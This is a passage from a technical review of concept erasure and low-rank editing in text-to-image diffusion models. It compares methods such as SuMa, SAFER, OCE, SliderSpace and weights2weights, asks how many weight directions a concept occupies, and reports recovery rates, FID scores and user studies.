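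| 0.10 | 30.01 | 29.39 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 21.59 | 6.53 | 5.09 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 21.17 | 7.56 | 5.64 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 20.99 | 10.06 | 5.33 |
| No protection (AdaVD) | 18.95 | 22.33 | 11.72 | 6.93 |

At γ = 0.05 and 0.10, the low FIDs are not evidence of good protection, because the edit has barely removed anyone. At 0.20, Lee's score drops to 17.19, and Cruise changes less than he does with AdaVD. Some protection therefore improved both removal and preservation, and only the direction of the edit had changed.

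Upman and colleagues describe Trump as more entangled with the retained faces and say that she needs a larger γ. Her score keeps falling up to γ = 1, while Lee's is lowest at 0.20, but hers falls by only 0.6 points after 0.20. These runs used one random seed, so this difference between the two people is weak evidence. Erasure collapses below 0.20 for both people, and this effect is much larger. The collapse is oddly sudden, given that d changes smoothly with γ, and no test covers values between 0.10 and 0.20.

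The choice of anchors had a large effect too. Compared with the default anchors, anchors closely related to Bruce Lee worsened his score from 17.19 to 22.88 and the FID for Cruise from 6.53 to 9.98. Upman and colleagues attribute this to the protected subspace absorbing what is specific to Lee. The number of anchors mattered less, with scores between 16.44 and 17.96 when two to ten were used.

### Does a concept have its own subspace?

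Much of Bruce Lee's value vector probably lies in directions shared with the anchors, the other people being protected. CARE uses only six anchors by default, which span at most six dimensions, yet strongly protecting those dimensions almost completely prevented the erasure. If Lee's subspace were orthogonal to those of the other people, his value vector would have no component along the anchors, and γ would not affect the erasure.

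Those shared directions may have nothing to do with faces. CARE doesn't subtract the average value vector before computing BᵀB, so the largest shared direction might be one that nearly all prompts have in common. The leftover direction may also fit the recorded prompt "Bruce Lee" too closely and miss him in longer sentences. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but none of them supports the idea of a separate subspace that an edit could simply delete.

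Null-space editing requires only the weaker claim that each concept has some component that the others lack, because Nc is non-zero whenever the target embedding lies outside the span of the preserved embeddings. With fewer than 768 preserved embeddings, almost any embedding will meet that condition, whether or not it evokes a concept. The existence of a precise rank-1 edit is therefore poor evidence that the model has a dedicated direction for the concept.

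The direction Nc also depends on the list of preserved concepts. Adding Tom Cruise to the list turns the reading direction for Bruce Lee away from Cruise's embedding, although nothing about Lee or the original model has changed. An edit that reads Nc therefore uses the difference between Lee and the concepts on that list.

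## Measuring a concept's subspace before removing it

Null-space methods use one direction per target because their designers give them one embedding per target. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead search for all the directions that evoke a concept and remove them together. Most of these methods find more than one direction, sometimes even for a single dog breed or painter. If these counts measured the dimensionality of the concepts themselves, they would undermine the inference from successful rank-1 edits that concepts are one-dimensional.

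### Erasing one embedding leaves others

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) tested whether erasing one embedding of a concept also erases the others. For each of five concepts, they used textual inversion on Stable Diffusion v1.4 to learn an embedding, and kept many versions of it from the later part of one training run. They then erased one version with Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat a target such as "Grumpy Cat" like a broader term such as "cat". All the other versions, whose cosine similarity to the erased one ranged from 0.6 to 1, also stopped evoking the concept.

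Nguyen and colleagues searched the edited model for a new embedding and found one that still produced the concept. Its cosine similarity to the earlier embeddings was only 0.3 to 0.4. They concluded that a concept corresponds to a subspace rather than a single embedding. They also proposed that erasing a subspace erases any embedding whose cosine similarity to it exceeds 0.6.

To find out how large the subspace must be, they alternated between erasing and searching, which produced a series of embeddings x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Let S hold the first t of them as columns. The similarity of a later embedding x to their span is

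cos(x, S(SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀx)

which compares x with its own projection onto the span. On average, this exceeded 0.6 once t reached 3. Nguyen and colleagues then erased the collected embeddings with STEREO, an earlier method that pushes the model's predictions away from several embeddings at once. After STEREO had erased two embeddings, a recovery search still succeeded 85.32% of the time. After it had erased three, the rate was 3.21%.

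That drop is strong evidence that two embeddings were too few, because the eraser and the recovery test stayed the same. The threshold of 0.6 has less support. It is the lowest similarity among embeddings from one training run, and the experiment produced no cases between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true cut-off could lie anywhere in that range.

A larger span always captures at least as much of x, so one might suspect that the similarity would pass 0.6 anyway. Suppose that every pair of embeddings had the same cosine similarity ρ. The similarity of a new embedding to the span of t others would then be

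√(tρ² / (1 + (t − 1)ρ))

With ρ between 0.3 and 0.4, this gives 0.41 to 0.52 for three embeddings. The higher measured value suggests that later embeddings overlapped more with the earlier ones, which would happen if the search was running out of new directions. Sample pictures are consistent with this. By the fifth round, the new embeddings no longer produced the celebrities or Van Gogh's style, and those for several other concepts repeated features from earlier rounds.

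A different stopping rule could give a different count. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) also enlarge the erased subspace in rounds and use a threshold of 0.6, but they apply it to a different quantity. They add a direction only if the part of a new unit vector that lies outside both the erased subspace and the subspace they want to preserve is longer than 0.6. If the preserved subspace played no role, they would stop adding directions once the similarity to the erased subspace reached 0.8, whereas Nguyen and colleagues would stop sooner, at 0.6.

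### Turning three embeddings into an edit

SuMa, short for Subspace Mapping, redirects the collected embeddings to a nearby reference subspace. Each embedding uⱼ that evokes the concept comes with an embedding vⱼ from an early stage of the same training run, when it still depicted something more general, such as an ordinary cat. In each cross-attention layer, the outputs for the vⱼ span the reference subspace. Let P be the projection onto it. SuMa trains the key and value projections W to minimise

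Σⱼ ‖(I − P)Wuⱼ‖² + Σⱼ ‖(I − P)Wvⱼ‖²

so that the outputs for the target embeddings move into the reference subspace and those for the reference embeddings stay there. It adds the loss from Concept Ablation, which acts on the model's noise predictions.

The table gives the share of images in which the concept reappeared after a recovery search on Stable Diffusion v1.4, followed by the FID on COCO captions. The unedited model's FID was 17.04.

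| Erased concepts | MACE | STEREO | SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Springer, garbage truck, golf ball | 86%, 17.15 | 5%, 27.33 | 12%, 18.33 |
| Three celebrities | 89%, 16.74 | 2%, 26.33 | 9%, 17.94 |
| Van Gogh's style | 84%, 16.57 | 0%, 28.04 | 5%, 17.18 |
| Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 | 97%, 16.93 | 3%, 27.04 | 17%, 22.34 |

SuMa resisted recovery nearly as well as STEREO and usually did much less damage to ordinary images. Its CLIP score on COCO captions, as a raw cosine, was between 0.29 and 0.33, compared with 0.33 for the unedited model. Nguyen and colleagues chose a nearby reference subspace to preserve related concepts, but they measured preservation only on those captions, so the scores don't show whether the edited model could still generate other cats or other dog breeds.

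When prompts used the concept's own name, the concept appeared in at most 7% of MACE's images and 4% of SuMa's. A test with names alone would therefore have shown almost none of the difference between the two methods.

An ablation suggests that SuMa's success does not come only from mapping a larger target subspace. A rank-3 change to each matrix can satisfy the mapping loss exactly for three target embeddings if the target and reference embeddings are linearly independent. When Nguyen and colleagues used the mapping loss alone, the recovery rate was 76% for Van Gogh, 73% for Elon Musk and 29% for garbage trucks. Adding the Concept Ablation loss lowered these rates to 5%, 9% and 3%, but the combined training does not limit the rank of the finished edit.

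The recovery rate also depended on the reference subspace. Taking the vⱼ from slightly later in the training run, when they resembled the target more closely, raised the rate for celebrities from 9% to 67%.

### Subspaces built from prompts and paintings

A different way to estimate a subspace is to collect many prompts about a concept and look for what their embeddings have in common. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, call their version SAFER. They had ChatGPT write prompts that place different objects in, say, Van Gogh's style, and modelled the embedding of prompt i as

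eᵢ = αᵢv + oᵢ + κᵢ

where v is the direction of the concept, αᵢ its strength in that prompt, oᵢ the contribution of the object and κᵢ everything else. They stacked the embeddings into a matrix, applied singular value decomposition and kept only the first component, u. SAFER then replaces each prompt embedding e with (I − uuᵀ)e. Building this step into a key or value projection W changes the matrix by −(Wu)uᵀ, which has rank 1.

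Chen and colleagues mistakenly argue that the objects and the noise average out, leaving a matrix of rank 1. Independence makes the products of different terms average out, but the variance of the objects remains. They also report that the first component explains most of the variance for Monet and for airplanes, but this alone is little evidence about either concept, because their algorithm does not subtract the average embedding before the decomposition. If the embeddings have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.8, the first component must account for at least 80% of their total squared length, whatever the prompts are about.

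The generated images are better evidence. Removing the first component eliminated Van Gogh's style from sample pictures, while removing only the second did not. This shows that the first component mattered more, but Chen and colleagues did not compare removing it alone with removing both.

After Chen and colleagues removed one component, computed from prompts that name Claude Monet, prompts that mentioned water lilies or "impression sunrise" still produced his style. They then learned an embedding from a picture of his *Water Lilies* and removed the first component of prompts containing that embedding. This eliminated the style for a water-lily prompt but left traces for "impression sunrise". Judging by the samples, also removing components from more of his paintings eliminated those traces.

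The expanded edit multiplies one projection per picture:

(I − u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − u₂u₂ᵀ)…

A subspace estimated from k pictures has at most k dimensions. SAFER adds a picture only if it is similar enough to the first one. This rule excludes pictures of other things, but it doesn't favour pictures that would add a new direction. Chen and colleagues give neither the similarity threshold nor the number of paintings, so their experiment shows that one direction was too few but not how many would be enough.

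In the ten-class object test that MACE used, CLIP recognised the class SAFER had erased in 8.2% of images prompted by name and 8.0% of those prompted by synonym, both slightly lower than for MACE. But recognition of the other nine classes fell to 91.1%, about six points lower than with MACE. On prompts especially likely to produce nudity, a detector found 22 exposed body parts after SAFER, 29 after MACE, 221 after the rank-1 adapter SPM and 376 with the unedited model. SPM's poor result may not be due to its rank alone, because SPM also differs from SAFER in its training and its gate.

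*Orthogonal Concept Erasure* (OCE) also works with subspaces, but the user chooses their size. It multiplies a key projection by a matrix Q that rotates or reflects all the columns together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them. To support this design, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports a small experiment with pictures of cats. Halving the weights barely affected the pictures, a small shared rotation changed what they showed, and rotating each column separately ruined their quality.

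To erase a list of concepts, OCE passes their embeddings through the original projection and finds an orthonormal basis G for the results. With a basis G* for the destination concepts, it forms

M = −GGᵀ(I − G*G*ᵀ) + W(K₀ + CCᵀ)Wᵀ

where C holds neighbouring concepts to preserve and K₀ averages over the token embeddings of ordinary captions. If the singular value decomposition of M is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. The decomposition finds the rotation and doesn't estimate the size of a concept. The target subspace has as many dimensions as there are linearly independent embeddings on the list, so 100 celebrities with one embedding each span at most 100. The change to the weights, (Q − I)W, can have a higher rank than that, because the rotation may turn other directions as well.

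The paper compares ways of treating the subspace but does not vary its size for a fixed concept. When the edit erased 100 celebrities, the version that matched each one separately to its destination left 7.59% of them recognisable and kept 91.37% of other celebrities recognisable. The subspace version, which still preserved concepts individually, improved these figures to 3.44% and 94.42%. In the object test, OCE left the erased class recognisable in 2.7% of images on average and kept recognition of the other classes at 98.6%. It beat SAFER on both measures without searching for extra directions, but the test did not include synonyms.

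### Narrow and broad concepts

Most prompts that produce Elon Musk probably use his name, but people can ask for violence without using any particular word. Cai and colleagues designed their method with this difference in mind. They wrote 400 prompts for each harmful concept, along with a version of each that leaves the concept out but keeps the rest of the scene. They generated images from each pair, embedded them with CLIP's image encoder, and subtracted one set of embeddings from the other. They then used k-means to group the differences into K clusters. The centre of each cluster is a "prototype", which they translated into a learned prompt pₖ.

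At generation time, the method compares the user's prompt with all the prototypes. If the closest one is similar enough, it subtracts that prototype's effect at each denoising step:

β · (ε(pₖ) − ε(∅))

where β sets the strength and ∅ is the empty prompt. The weights do not change, and only one prototype acts on any given prompt.

Cai and colleagues doubled the number of prototypes, K, from 1 up to 128 for the concepts "sexual" and "shocking". As K rose to 16, detections of unwanted content fell, but so did the CLIP score between images and prompts. Beyond 16, the CLIP score recovered much of its loss while erasure remained about as good. They chose 16 as a compromise. They used one prototype for styles and two for characters, based on how broad they judged those concepts to be, and did not repeat the sweep for them. The difference between 16 and 1 therefore partly reflects their assumptions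 about breadth.

The next table gives the share of images that a classifier flagged as inappropriate. AdaVD removes one direction at each token position, and ESD has no rank limit.

| Category of prompt | Unedited | AdaVD | ESD | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 54.5% | 2.7% | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| Violence | 40.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 17.5% | 16.1% | 10.1% |
| Hate | 21.2% | 10.4% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

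The prototypes did clearly better than AdaVD on violence, hate and shocking content, as expected if these concepts need several directions. On sexual content, which is also broad, AdaVD came within one point of the prototypes despite using a single direction. ESD roughly matched the prototypes on violence and hate without dividing either concept into parts, so explicit prototypes are not the only way to cover a broad concept.

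Saha and colleagues' results also suggest that broad concepts need more directions. When they enlarged the erased subspace in rounds, recovery of nudity fell from 24% to 3.4%, while recovery of Van Gogh fell from 10% to 6% and recovery of garbage trucks from 13% to 8.6%. Only one of these concepts is broad, however, and the subspace already had several directions before the rounds began. SuMa could not use its usual procedure for nudity because even the early embeddings depicted nudity, so they provided no reference subspace.

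"Narrow" concepts also differ in how widely they are spread across a model. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) measured how much each part of a model contributes to an erasure. The effect was spread over more parts for artistic styles than for objects or celebrities, so intervening in a few parts suppressed styles more slowly. This is a reason to doubt that a style is simpler than a cartoon character, although a concept spread over many parts could still use one direction in each.

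### What the counts measure

The methods disagree about the size of the same concept. For Van Gogh's style, for example, they use the following numbers of directions.

| Method | Directions | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| SuMa | About 3 | Rounds of searching and the 0.6 threshold |
| SAFER | Up to one per reference picture | The pictures the user supplies and a similarity threshold |
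| OCE | 1, if the user lists one embedding | The user's list |
| Prototypes | 1 | A setting chosen for all styles |

All four methods edit or steer Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the variation must come from the procedures. Some of it reflects real differences in phrasing. Prompts about water lilies and sunrises evoked Monet's style in ways that his name did not cover, and a subspace built from more varied examples will tend to cover more such prompts. Similarly, *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate words related to a concept, adds synonyms and example sentences, and keeps the top k components of the resulting embeddings, so the subspace depends on both the vocabulary and k.

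The number of cluster centres is an even worse measure of how many independent directions a concept has. K-means returns 16 clusters when set to 16, and their centres could lie along a single line. When Cai and colleagues compared the 16 prototypes for "sexual" with CLIP's vocabulary, four matched words for explicit nudity, three matched lingerie and swimwear, and one matched nothing clearly, so they labelled it noise. The prototypes for violence included one close to "bartender" and "waitress" and another close to "stadiums" and "cheerleader", which probably reflect settings in the violent images rather than violence itself. The number of useful prototypes shows only how finely one should divide the prompts.

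*CleanVideo* (2026), which erases concepts from video generators, sets an upper bound on the rank of a concept's effect: twice the product of the number of attention heads, the size of each head and the number of edited layers. With 16 heads of size 64 and one layer, the bound is 2,048. It depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for a golf ball as for violence. The paper then keeps only the top k directions, so its count also depends on the chosen cut-off. LEACE's count is supported by a theorem, but it would assign at most one dimension to any yes-or-no concept.

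SuMa's figure of three is better founded than these, because adding the third embedding changed the outcome of an independent test. But the search ran on edited models, so it found the gaps that Concept Ablation had left, and another eraser might leave more or fewer. When Nguyen and colleagues edited a model with the mapping loss alone, the embeddings they recovered for celebrities evoked the right person only in the edited model, so those embeddings can't be dimensions of the original concept. The embeddings from the collection rounds don't have this problem, since they also worked in the original model.

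### How one direction can cover several embeddings

As with SuPLoRA's 30 celebrities, one reading direction can serve several linearly independent embeddings if the same shift disrupts the concept in each case. Suppose three embeddings of a concept, each of length 1, have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.35, in the middle of the range that Nguyen and colleagues found between rounds. They span three dimensions. Now choose

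β = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) / 1.7

Then βᵀuⱼ = (1 + 0.35 + 0.35) / 1.7 = 1 for all three embeddings, so a rank-1 edit αβᵀ shifts each output by the full α. The length of β is 1.33, compared with 1 for an edit that targets only one embedding, so covering all three makes the edit only moderately larger.

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment much like this example. They searched for the single embedding whose keys and values were closest to those of the three they had collected, which amounts to averaging the three. Erasing an arbitrary one of the three had left the other two working, but erasing the average disabled all three. A further search still brought the concept back. They used Concept Ablation, which has no rank limit, so the experiment did not test rank-1 edits, but the algebra gives reason to expect a similar weakness in them. Within the span of u₁, u₂ and u₃, the edit above leaves a plane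 of embeddings unchanged, including u₁ − u₂. Ordinary prompts may never land near that plane, and many of its embeddings may not evoke the concept, but it is possible to search for those that do.

A rank-1 edit can succeed even if the concept's subspace has several dimensions, because removing a subspace is a stronger requirement than moving every embedding on a short list. It covers every linear combination of those embeddings. Three directions are still few in a 768-dimensional space, so SuMa's result is much stronger evidence against a single direction than against low dimension. The failure of the mapping loss on its own is a more serious difficulty, because it suggests that a small set of directions can evoke a concept without covering all the ways the edited model can still draw it.

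## Splitting one concept into many low-rank directions

SuMa and SAFER collect directions that represent different ways of prompting for a concept. Pictures of a concept can also vary while the prompt stays the same, as the elf example showed. Some researchers split this variety into dozens or thousands of directions and control each with a rank-1 edit. An edit that changes only one thing about an elf can easily have low rank, even if elves vary in many ways.

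### From one prompt to 64 sliders

*SliderSpace* presents a way to find such directions without a list of attributes from the user. The method generates about 5,000 images from one prompt with different seeds. At each denoising step, it estimates the final image by extrapolating from the current noise prediction. It embeds the estimates with CLIP's image encoder and applies principal component analysis, which gives orthogonal directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how much the embeddings vary along them. It then trains one LoRA per direction to minimise

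1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ)

where Δφᵢ is the change in an image's CLIP embedding when LoRA i is switched on. The default rank is 1.

The main experiments used a version of SDXL that generates an image in four steps. The researchers trained 32 sliders for concepts such as "monster" and 64 for the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist". They generated 2,500 images per concept, each with three of the 32 sliders switched on at random. These images matched the prompt about as well as the unedited model's and varied more on DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look.

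In a user study, people judged SliderSpace's image grids more diverse than the four-step model's 72.4% of the time and more diverse than ordinary SDXL's 65.3% of the time. The comparison with ordinary SDXL is the better test of variety, because four-step models tend to produce nearly the same image for every seed, so almost any random change would make their output more diverse.

For art, SliderSpace compared its images with images prompted by the names of 4,388 artists whom SDXL can imitate, a list that hobbyists compiled by hand. People found the two sets about equally diverse, choosing SliderSpace 54% of the time, and found the SliderSpace images more useful 63% of the time. Combinations of 64 sliders can therefore look as varied as images prompted by thousands of artists' names, although a slider need not correspond to any one artist.

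### Where the number of directions comes from

The user sets the number of sliders, so 32 doesn't measure how many dimensions "monster" has. In an experiment on art styles that varied the number, the FID between the SliderSpace images and those prompted by artists' names improved up to about 40 directions and then levelled off. With ten directions, SliderSpace matched the FID of 64 Concept Sliders that the researchers had chosen by hand. The number of sliders needed for a given variety thus depends heavily on how one chooses them. It also depends on how one combines them, since ten sliders allow 120 sets of three.

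Comparing concepts is more informative, because the procedure stays the same. Images of a "person" varied about as much along their 50th component as images of "waterfalls" did along their 20th. With a cut-off at that level of variance, "person" would have about 50 directions and "waterfalls" about 20. The researchers attribute the difference to how often each concept occurs in the training data. Another possible reason is that CLIP is more sensitive to differences between people than to differences between waterfalls.

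The choice of encoder also determines which directions the method finds. When the researchers replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the sliders for "person" controlled finer details of the face. When they applied the analysis to the estimated images themselves, the sliders changed colour, texture and shape more than meaning. The directions are orthogonal only in the chosen encoder's space, and the training loss does not encourage the weight edits to be orthogonal.

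The directions can also work for other concepts. Sliders trained on "person" worked for "police" and "athlete", and some even worked for "dog".

### A space of face adapters

In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) looked for principal components in the weights instead of the images. They started from about 65,000 photographs in CelebA, a labelled collection of celebrity portraits, and generated ten synthetic portraits from each. They then trained a separate LoRA on each set of ten with DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject and ties it to an identifier in the prompt. The base model was a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

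Each LoRA has rank 1 and edits 64 query and value projection matrices, with two factors per matrix. Dravid and colleagues joined the 99,648 numbers in these factors into one vector θ per LoRA. They applied principal component analysis to the 65,000 vectors and called the resulting space weights2weights.

Drawing a random coefficient for each component, using the mean and spread found in the collection, creates a new person. In the sample pictures, the new people look realistic and stay recognisable across prompts. They share some features, such as the jawline, with the most similar face in the collection, but aren't copies of it.

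To edit a person, Dravid and colleagues fit a linear classifier that predicts an attribute, such as narrow eyes, from the first 1,000 components. They then move the person's vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary:

θ_edit = θ + αn

where n is the direction and α the strength. The table compares these edits with Concept Sliders on people whom Dravid and colleagues had kept out of the collection. The identity score is the similarity between FaceNet's embeddings of the face before and after the edit.

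| Edit | Identity score, Concept Sliders | Identity score, weights2weights | LPIPS, Concept Sliders | LPIPS, weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Chubbiness | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The new edits kept the person more recognisable and usually changed less of the picture. In a small user study, people preferred them 71.6% of the time. Part of the advantage probably comes from the data, since the classifiers behind the new edits were trained on tens of thousands of labelled faces, while the sliders were trained on contrasting text prompts.

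### One edit and a family of edits

The edit for each person in this collection adds a rank-1 matrix, baᵀ, to each weight matrix, where a is the input direction and b is the output direction. Edits of this form still allow people to differ in many ways. A rank-1 matrix with m rows and n columns depends on m + n numbers, minus one because doubling b and halving a leaves the product unchanged. The edit to a 320 × 768 value projection can therefore vary in 1,087 independent ways, and the edits to all 64 matrices together can vary in 99,584.

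A family of rank-1 edits can therefore have any dimension up to 99,584, and a family of high-rank edits can have dimension 1, as when a user turns a single unrestricted slider up and down. Rank describes what one edit does to a layer's input, while the dimension of a family describes how its edits differ from one another.

New people in the space also have rank-1 edits, but only because of how Dravid and colleagues built it. They treat a and b as separate lists of numbers, so an equal mixture of two people is

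½(b₁ + b₂) · ½(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ

which has rank 1. Averaging the two weight edits themselves would give ½(b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ), which usually has rank 2. As with closed-form erasure, the low rank follows from the formula.

This construction also complicates the idea of one direction per attribute. If n_a and n_b are the parts of n that apply to a given matrix, the edit changes that matrix by

α(b n_aᵀ + n_b aᵀ) + α² n_b n_aᵀ

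The first two terms contain the person's own a and b, so narrowing two people's eyes changes the model's weights differently for each of them, even though their vectors θ move in the same direction in the space of factors. Each weight change is a matrix of rank up to 2, and the attribute has no single direction in the space of weight changes.

### How many components a face needs

Dravid and colleagues kept different numbers of components for different tasks, and 1,000 worked best for editing. With only 100, the direction for a goatee relied partly on skin colour, and with 10,000 it could also change the eyes or clothes.

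For reconstructing a person from a single photograph, 1,000 components were too few to produce a consistent identity, and 20,000 reproduced the photograph too closely regardless of the prompt. The chosen number, 10,000, gave an average identity score of 0.64 on 100 new faces. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA scored 0.43 when trained on the same photograph and 0.69 when trained on several images of the person. The restriction to known kinds of faces probably helped because one photograph contains too little information to determine 99,648 numbers.

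The score also rose as more people were added to the collection, so the useful number of components partly reflects the collection's size. Smaller collections strictly limit the number of components. The same procedure, repeated with 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car, can yield at most 119 and 196 components, respectively.

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) returned to the face collection and trained a nonlinear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on 5,734 of the adapters. The first principal component of the compressed adapters accounted for 3.1% of the variance, the first ten for 11.9% and the first 256 for 40.9%. If the variance were spread evenly over all components, the first 256 would account for about 4.5%. The collection therefore has a good deal of structure, but no small number of directions accounts for most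 of the variance.

Even so, 256 components were enough to generate clearly different people, so much of the remaining variance may have little to do with how a face looks. Some of it could come from differences between training runs or source photographs, since the full collection typically has several adapters per person (64,974 adapters for 9,256 people). The percentages also describe variance in the autoencoder's compressed space, which may exaggerate some differences between the original weights and shrink others.

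When Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise to the raw weights at 0.75 times the collection's standard deviation, most faces turned into texture. The same relative amount of noise in the compressed space left people recognisable. Working face adapters therefore seem to fill only a small part of the 99,648-dimensional weight space, though the experiment did not measure that part's dimension.

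They also trained some rank-2 face adapters, which have 199,296 numbers each. A single autoencoder with the same size of compressed space could reconstruct recognisable people from adapters of both ranks. It was less accurate than the original autoencoder, with an LPIPS of 0.29 for rank-1 adapters compared with 0.22. People don't vary in twice as many ways just because twice as many weights describe each of them.

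### Collections of artistic styles

In two collections of style adapters, the number of principal components that worked best for clustering the adapters by style was close to the number of styles. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, trained 30 rank-16 LoRAs for each of 140 artists, each on a different selection of 15 paintings. They reduced the weights to their principal components and tested whether a clustering algorithm could group the adapters by artist. Clustering worked best with 149 components. For a second collection, of 25 architectural styles, the best number was 23.

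These numbers are close to the k − 1 limit from LEACE, which is 139 for the artists and 24 for the buildings. Adding another 100 artists would probably raise the best number of components, even though Van Gogh's style would be no more complex.

The same experiment gives some evidence about where a style edit acts. Liu and colleagues scored the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, where 100% means they match the artists' names perfectly. Groupings based on weights from the feedforward layers, which process each image position separately, scored 96.5%, and those based on self-attention, which relates image positions to one another, scored 94.8%. Groupings based on cross-attention weights scored only 67.3%, possibly because each LoRA tied its style to a random identifier instead of words that describe the style. Still, an adapter can evidently learn a style mainly through layers that UCE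 and MACE don't edit.

### The effective rank of a single adapter

Adapters that people share online often have a higher rank than they seem to need. In *ImageGem*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 10,178 SDXL LoRAs, with an average rank of about 24, from the model-sharing site Civitai. They reduced every matrix to its largest singular component, which has rank 1, then used CLIP to compare images made with the original and rank-1 LoRAs to those of the unedited model. The average similarity was 0.811 for the rank-1 versions and 0.756 for the originals, where 1 would mean no measurable change.

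Guo and colleagues conclude that the top component captures most of the useful information. By this measure, the rank-1 versions kept about 77% of the original LoRAs' effect. But the test shows only that the rank-1 versions still changed the picture a lot. It didn't compare their images with those of the full LoRAs, so the rank-1 versions may have lost part of the intended character or style.

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) tests something closer to the concept itself. Its method tries to identify what an adapter depicts using only the leading input directions of the edit at each place the adapter acts. The table gives the discrepancy between the recovered and true concepts, so lower is better.

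| What the adapter depicts | 1 direction kept | 2 directions kept | 4 directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.088 |
| Synthetic people | 0.202 | 0.178 | 0.181 |
| Anime characters | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.144 |
| Average | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.127 |

Keeping one direction worked nearly as well as keeping two for real people, but somewhat worse for the other groups. Keeping four didn't help, which the paper attributes to the weaker directions included. These results suggest that a few directions per matrix are enough to identify one person or character, but they provide little evidence about how many would describe all the people a model can draw.

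### When adapters share directions

If adapters for many different concepts all used the same few directions, the variety across concepts might be small. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, argue that networks with the same architecture tend to learn within a shared low-dimensional subspace. Most of their evidence comes from language models and image classifiers, but they also tested public style LoRAs for SDXL. They found the LoRAs' main shared directions and projected each LoRA onto them. The projection preserved the styles, with an average CLIP score across ten styles of 19.73 before it and 19.83 after.

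This kind of subspace limits which directions in a layer the adapters can use, but each adapter keeps its own coefficients. If all adapters share the same 16 input directions in a layer with 1,280 outputs, they can still differ in 16 × 1,280 = 20,480 coefficients. Kaushik and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the thousands of components in weights2weights.

Some of the sharing is also unavoidable, because a layer's width limits how many independent directions its adapters can have. *LoRASpace* (2026) reports that the shared subspace of a real collection of diffusion LoRAs is much smaller than the sum of their ranks, and it distinguishes alignment between adapters from the effect of this limit. For example, the ranks of 200 rank-16 LoRAs add up to 3,200, but in a layer with 1,280 outputs their writing directions can't span more than 1,280 dimensions, even if the adapters have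 nothing in common.

Training can make adapters look alike too. *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026) uses a two-dimensional map to compare the weights of LoRAs trained for two image-editing tasks. Both groups stayed close to their starting values and largely overlapped. Such maps can distort distances, but the overlap is a reason for caution. Adapters with different purposes may share directions simply because training moved them only a short way from their starting values.
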